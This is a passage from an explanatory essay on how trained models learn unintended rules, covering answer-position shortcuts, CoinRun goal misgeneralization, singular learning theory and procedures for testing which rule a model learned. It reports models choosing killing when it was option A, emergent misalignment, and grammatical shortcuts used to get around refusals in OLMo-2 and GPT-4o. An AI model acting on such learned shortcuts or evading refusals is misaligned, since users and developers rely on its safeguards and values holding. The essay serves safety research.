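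The habit of choosing A also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 MMLU questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% for models trained on varied positions. Two of its three runs still chose A about 84% of the time after the corrective training. Mishra and colleagues also asked the model to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A but never when it was option B, so the training had changed how it responded to the letter rather than to the careers themselves.

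Most regularities in real text are much harder to notice than an answer that is always A. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and Sagun (2025) studied a subtler shortcut, in which models associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area. This association can override the sentence's meaning. The researchers also used it to get around refusals in OLMo-2-7B Instruct and GPT-4o, so such a shortcut can weaken a model's safeguards as well as its accuracy.

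### How other examples can settle the rule

Examples of one task can influence which rule a model uses for another. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The models could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Only the second rule is correct in English.

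| Statement | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

All the training questions resembled the first row, so both rules fitted them perfectly. The researchers then varied a separate task in which the model only copied statements. Some versions included statements with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the second row. Without such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule for questions. When all the copied statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. A developer may therefore be able to change which rule a model learns without adding examples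 of the task itself, much as alignment pretraining can influence choices that later examples leave open.

Mixed data gave less predictable results. When 10% of the copied statements had the simpler structure, each run that settled on a rule nearly always applied it, whether it was the correct rule or the wrong one. Other runs switched back and forth between the two rules during training. All the runs scored perfectly on ordinary questions.

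The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five, models memorized how to handle each one and could not extend the rule to others. Training was unstable with between 5 and 20. With at least 50, models reliably learned a general rule, but it was the wrong one if nearly all the statements had the simpler structure. These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, so the numbers do not apply to ordinary corpora, but the experiment shows that varied data alone is not enough to teach the intended rule.

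### Why training may settle on a simpler rule

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may learn the wrong rule even when the data favour the right one. The argument uses singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning by Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

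The probability of a rule depends on how well it fits the data and on how many parameter settings produce it. A simple rule leaves many parameters free to vary, so more settings produce it. After n samples, the theory gives each rule an approximate cost of

n × loss + λ × ln n

and the rule with the lower cost is more probable. The complexity λ, called the local learning coefficient, is roughly the number of parameters the rule effectively uses. The first part grows in proportion to the data, while the second grows only with its logarithm. Bayesian inference therefore prefers a simpler, less accurate rule as long as

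n / ln n < complexity gap / loss gap

If the complexity gap is 10 and the loss gap is 0.01 nats per sample, their ratio is 1,000, and n / ln n reaches that value at about 9,100 samples.

| Samples | Extra cost of the simple rule's errors | Extra cost of the accurate rule's complexity | More probable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85 | Simple |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | Equal |
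| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | Accurate |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Accurate |

The change is abrupt. At 10,000 samples, the accurate rule is already about 2,700 times as probable as the simple one.

If two rules agree on every training example, their loss gap is zero, and training still favors the simpler one however much similar data the developer adds. Separating examples, on which the rules disagree, create a gap. Suppose the simple rule's loss is 0.5 nats higher on each separating example and the complexity gap remains 10.

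| Share of separating examples | Loss gap | Samples needed for the switch | Separating examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No switch | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | 117,000 | 233 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 9,100 | 182 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 650 | 129 |

In this calculation, the number of separating examples matters more than their share, since about 130 to 230 are enough even as the share varies a hundredfold. A few targeted examples would therefore be much more effective than a large amount of ambiguous data. But a rule's complexity depends on the data, so a real complexity gap might change with the mixture.

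Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a model could learn a crude rule that fits most of the training examples but misses the many exceptions and fine distinctions in human values. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or robot gives up some accuracy for simplicity, which could favour the crude rule further. Developers should therefore test the compressed version as well as the original.

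The argument has several weak points. Developers train models by gradient descent, which follows one path through the possible parameter settings and need not end at the most probable ones. The formula also omits smaller terms that may matter when there is little data. Nobody has measured the complexity of an aligned rule and a misaligned one in a large language model, so we cannot use the formula to predict when a model would learn either rule.

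Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested whether gradient descent behaves similarly. They trained small transformers to predict the next value in sequences of numerical examples, each following one of M linear formulas. The model could use ridge regression, a general method that works for new formulas, or memorize the M formulas and work out which one applied. The memorizing solution gives a lower training loss but becomes more complex as M grows.

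With 16 to 128 formulas, the models first approached the general solution and then moved to memorization, and their loss on new formulas fell and later rose. This pattern began at around the number of formulas where the estimated complexity of the memorizing solution rose above that of the general solution. These results fit the theory's prediction that a simple solution can appear first and later give way to a more accurate one.

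The theory also predicts that models trained on any finite number of formulas will eventually memorize them, but models trained on 362 or more kept using the general method until training ended. Carroll and colleagues could not establish whether the models lacked capacity, had not trained long enough, or differed from Bayesian inference in some other way.

In this experiment, the simpler rule worked better on new cases, but longer training replaced it with a worse one. Simplicity is therefore a danger only when the simpler rule is unintended. A developer who tests only the final model could miss a better version from earlier in training.

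In emergent misalignment, the harmful rule may be the simpler one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving only on the subject of the training data, although it does not test the formula.

### A procedure for separating the rules

A developer can begin by listing the rules that would score well on the training data. These rules could rely on anything that usually accompanies the right answer, such as its position, its length, the wording of the question or the user's approval. The developer may find others by asking what the model could ignore and still score well. The list will never be complete, and an unintended rule that nobody has thought of will go undetected in every later step.

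For each pair of rules, the developer then builds a test where the two rules would produce different behaviour. Here are three possible rules for CoinRun and where each would lead the agent.

| Rule | Training level | Coin in the middle | Coin elsewhere, end wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Right end | The coin | The coin |
| Reach the end wall | Right end | Right end | Stops at the wall |
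| Keep moving right | Right end | Right end | Continues through the wall |

Moving the coin separates the intended rule from the other two rules, but only the last test can distinguish those two from each other. Langosco and colleagues ran that test. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

To check which rule a language model learned, a developer can compare results across groups of examples, change the test data in one chosen way, or change a single feature of each example to see whether the answer changes. Swapping the two careers was a test of the third kind, which gives the clearest evidence because everything else stays the same. Such tests can mislead if the change makes the example harder or unnatural, because the model may then fail from inability rather than because it learned a different rule. The developer should therefore check that the model still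 follows some rule competently.

The next step is to add some separating examples to the training data and hold others out for testing. If the added examples share a feature that the rest of the data lacks, the model may learn to use the intended rule only when it sees that feature. For instance, if every level with a displaced coin had a blue background, the agent might search for the coin on blue levels and keep running right on the rest. Using examples in several formats and from several sources makes this less likely. Training with several random seeds can show whether the new mixture reliably teaches the intended rule or only makes the model more likely to learn it.

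*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to automatically choose examples that separate the intended goal from a wrong one, by training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. It also shows that ordinary scores are not enough to check which goal an agent learned, because nearly every agent did well on levels that did not separate the goals, including agents that pursued the wrong goal on other levels.

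After retraining, the developer should test on new cases that differ from the added examples in subject and format. Some of the models that had learned to answer A, for example, improved on mathematics but kept the habit in other subjects. A retest can also give a false impression of success. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but the effect came largely from differences in response length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

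The number of tests limits what a developer can conclude. If a model passes all of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time. In a million uses, that rate would mean about 10,000 failures. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the cases the model will handle in use.

Where possible, the developer should also look inside the model. The CoinRun agents had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward would follow. The estimate was highest at the end wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to it, which shows that the estimate did not depend on the intended goal. But a developer who looked only at this part would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, when it walked through.

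Inspection can also reveal that a model doesn't represent the information a monitoring method needs. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake, apparently because that state did not represent the coin at all.

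A different approach is to train a model a little further and see what it learns easily. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets. After the model was fine-tuned to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which part of the data was used for the test. The model had apparently learned a collection of local rules instead of Newton's laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, so more data of the same kind may not correct such a failure. However, the method depends on choosing the right question, because a model could have learned a sound rule that is hard to express as a force.

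Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than studying its internal activity, but it is not a substitute. Someone who read only the reasoning of the models trained to answer A would often have concluded that the models were solving the problem and acting on the result.

### Is testing enough?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers need a theory of how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. They consider two objections.

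One objection is that testing has been enough for today's models, which developers built with almost no theory of this kind, and may be enough to make future ones safe. In reply, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to the steam engine. Engineers developed it mainly by trial and error, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents led governments to investigate, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. Nuclear power plants depend on theory even more. Advanced AI systems, they argue, could likewise create conditions far outside their training data.

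The analogy makes the concern plausible but doesn't show that AI development will follow the same course. Testing has also achieved more than the reply suggests. Experiments uncovered the failures in CoinRun and in the models that answered A. In CoinRun, a simple change to the training levels largely fixed the problem without any theory of internal structure.

Still, the researchers had built those ambiguities themselves and knew where to look. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed before the results came out failed to predict emergent misalignment. Experiments found the effect anyway, which favours testing, but the failed prediction suggests that a list of rival rules can omit important ones. Testing is also limited in principle, because tests confined to an environment that is ambiguous between two goals cannot distinguish them. *The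 Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in such an environment can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, though the proof does not show how often this happens.

Testing is a reasonable basis for releasing a model when developers can reproduce the conditions of its use and failures are recoverable. It is a much weaker basis when a single failure would be catastrophic, or when the model will face situations that nobody can safely recreate in a test.

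The opposite objection is that neural networks can't be understood deeply, so effort should go into policy and safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that researchers have already found meaningful structure inside large language models by breaking their internal activity into recognizable features. They suggest that larger models might be even easier to interpret, and they point out that studying the inside of a star once seemed impossible. They also concede that researchers may never understand models well enough for safety.

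There is good evidence that researchers can understand some of what a model has learned, but recognizing its features is much less than being able to predict its behavior. The planetary model suggests that a network that has learned many local rules may have no compact rule for researchers to find. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

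Partial understanding could still help developers predict which unintended rules a model is most likely to learn, and so choose which tests to run. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for predicting agents' behaviour from how they were trained. The method fits the measurements well for agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. These agents are far simpler than large language models, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such predictions are impossible in general.
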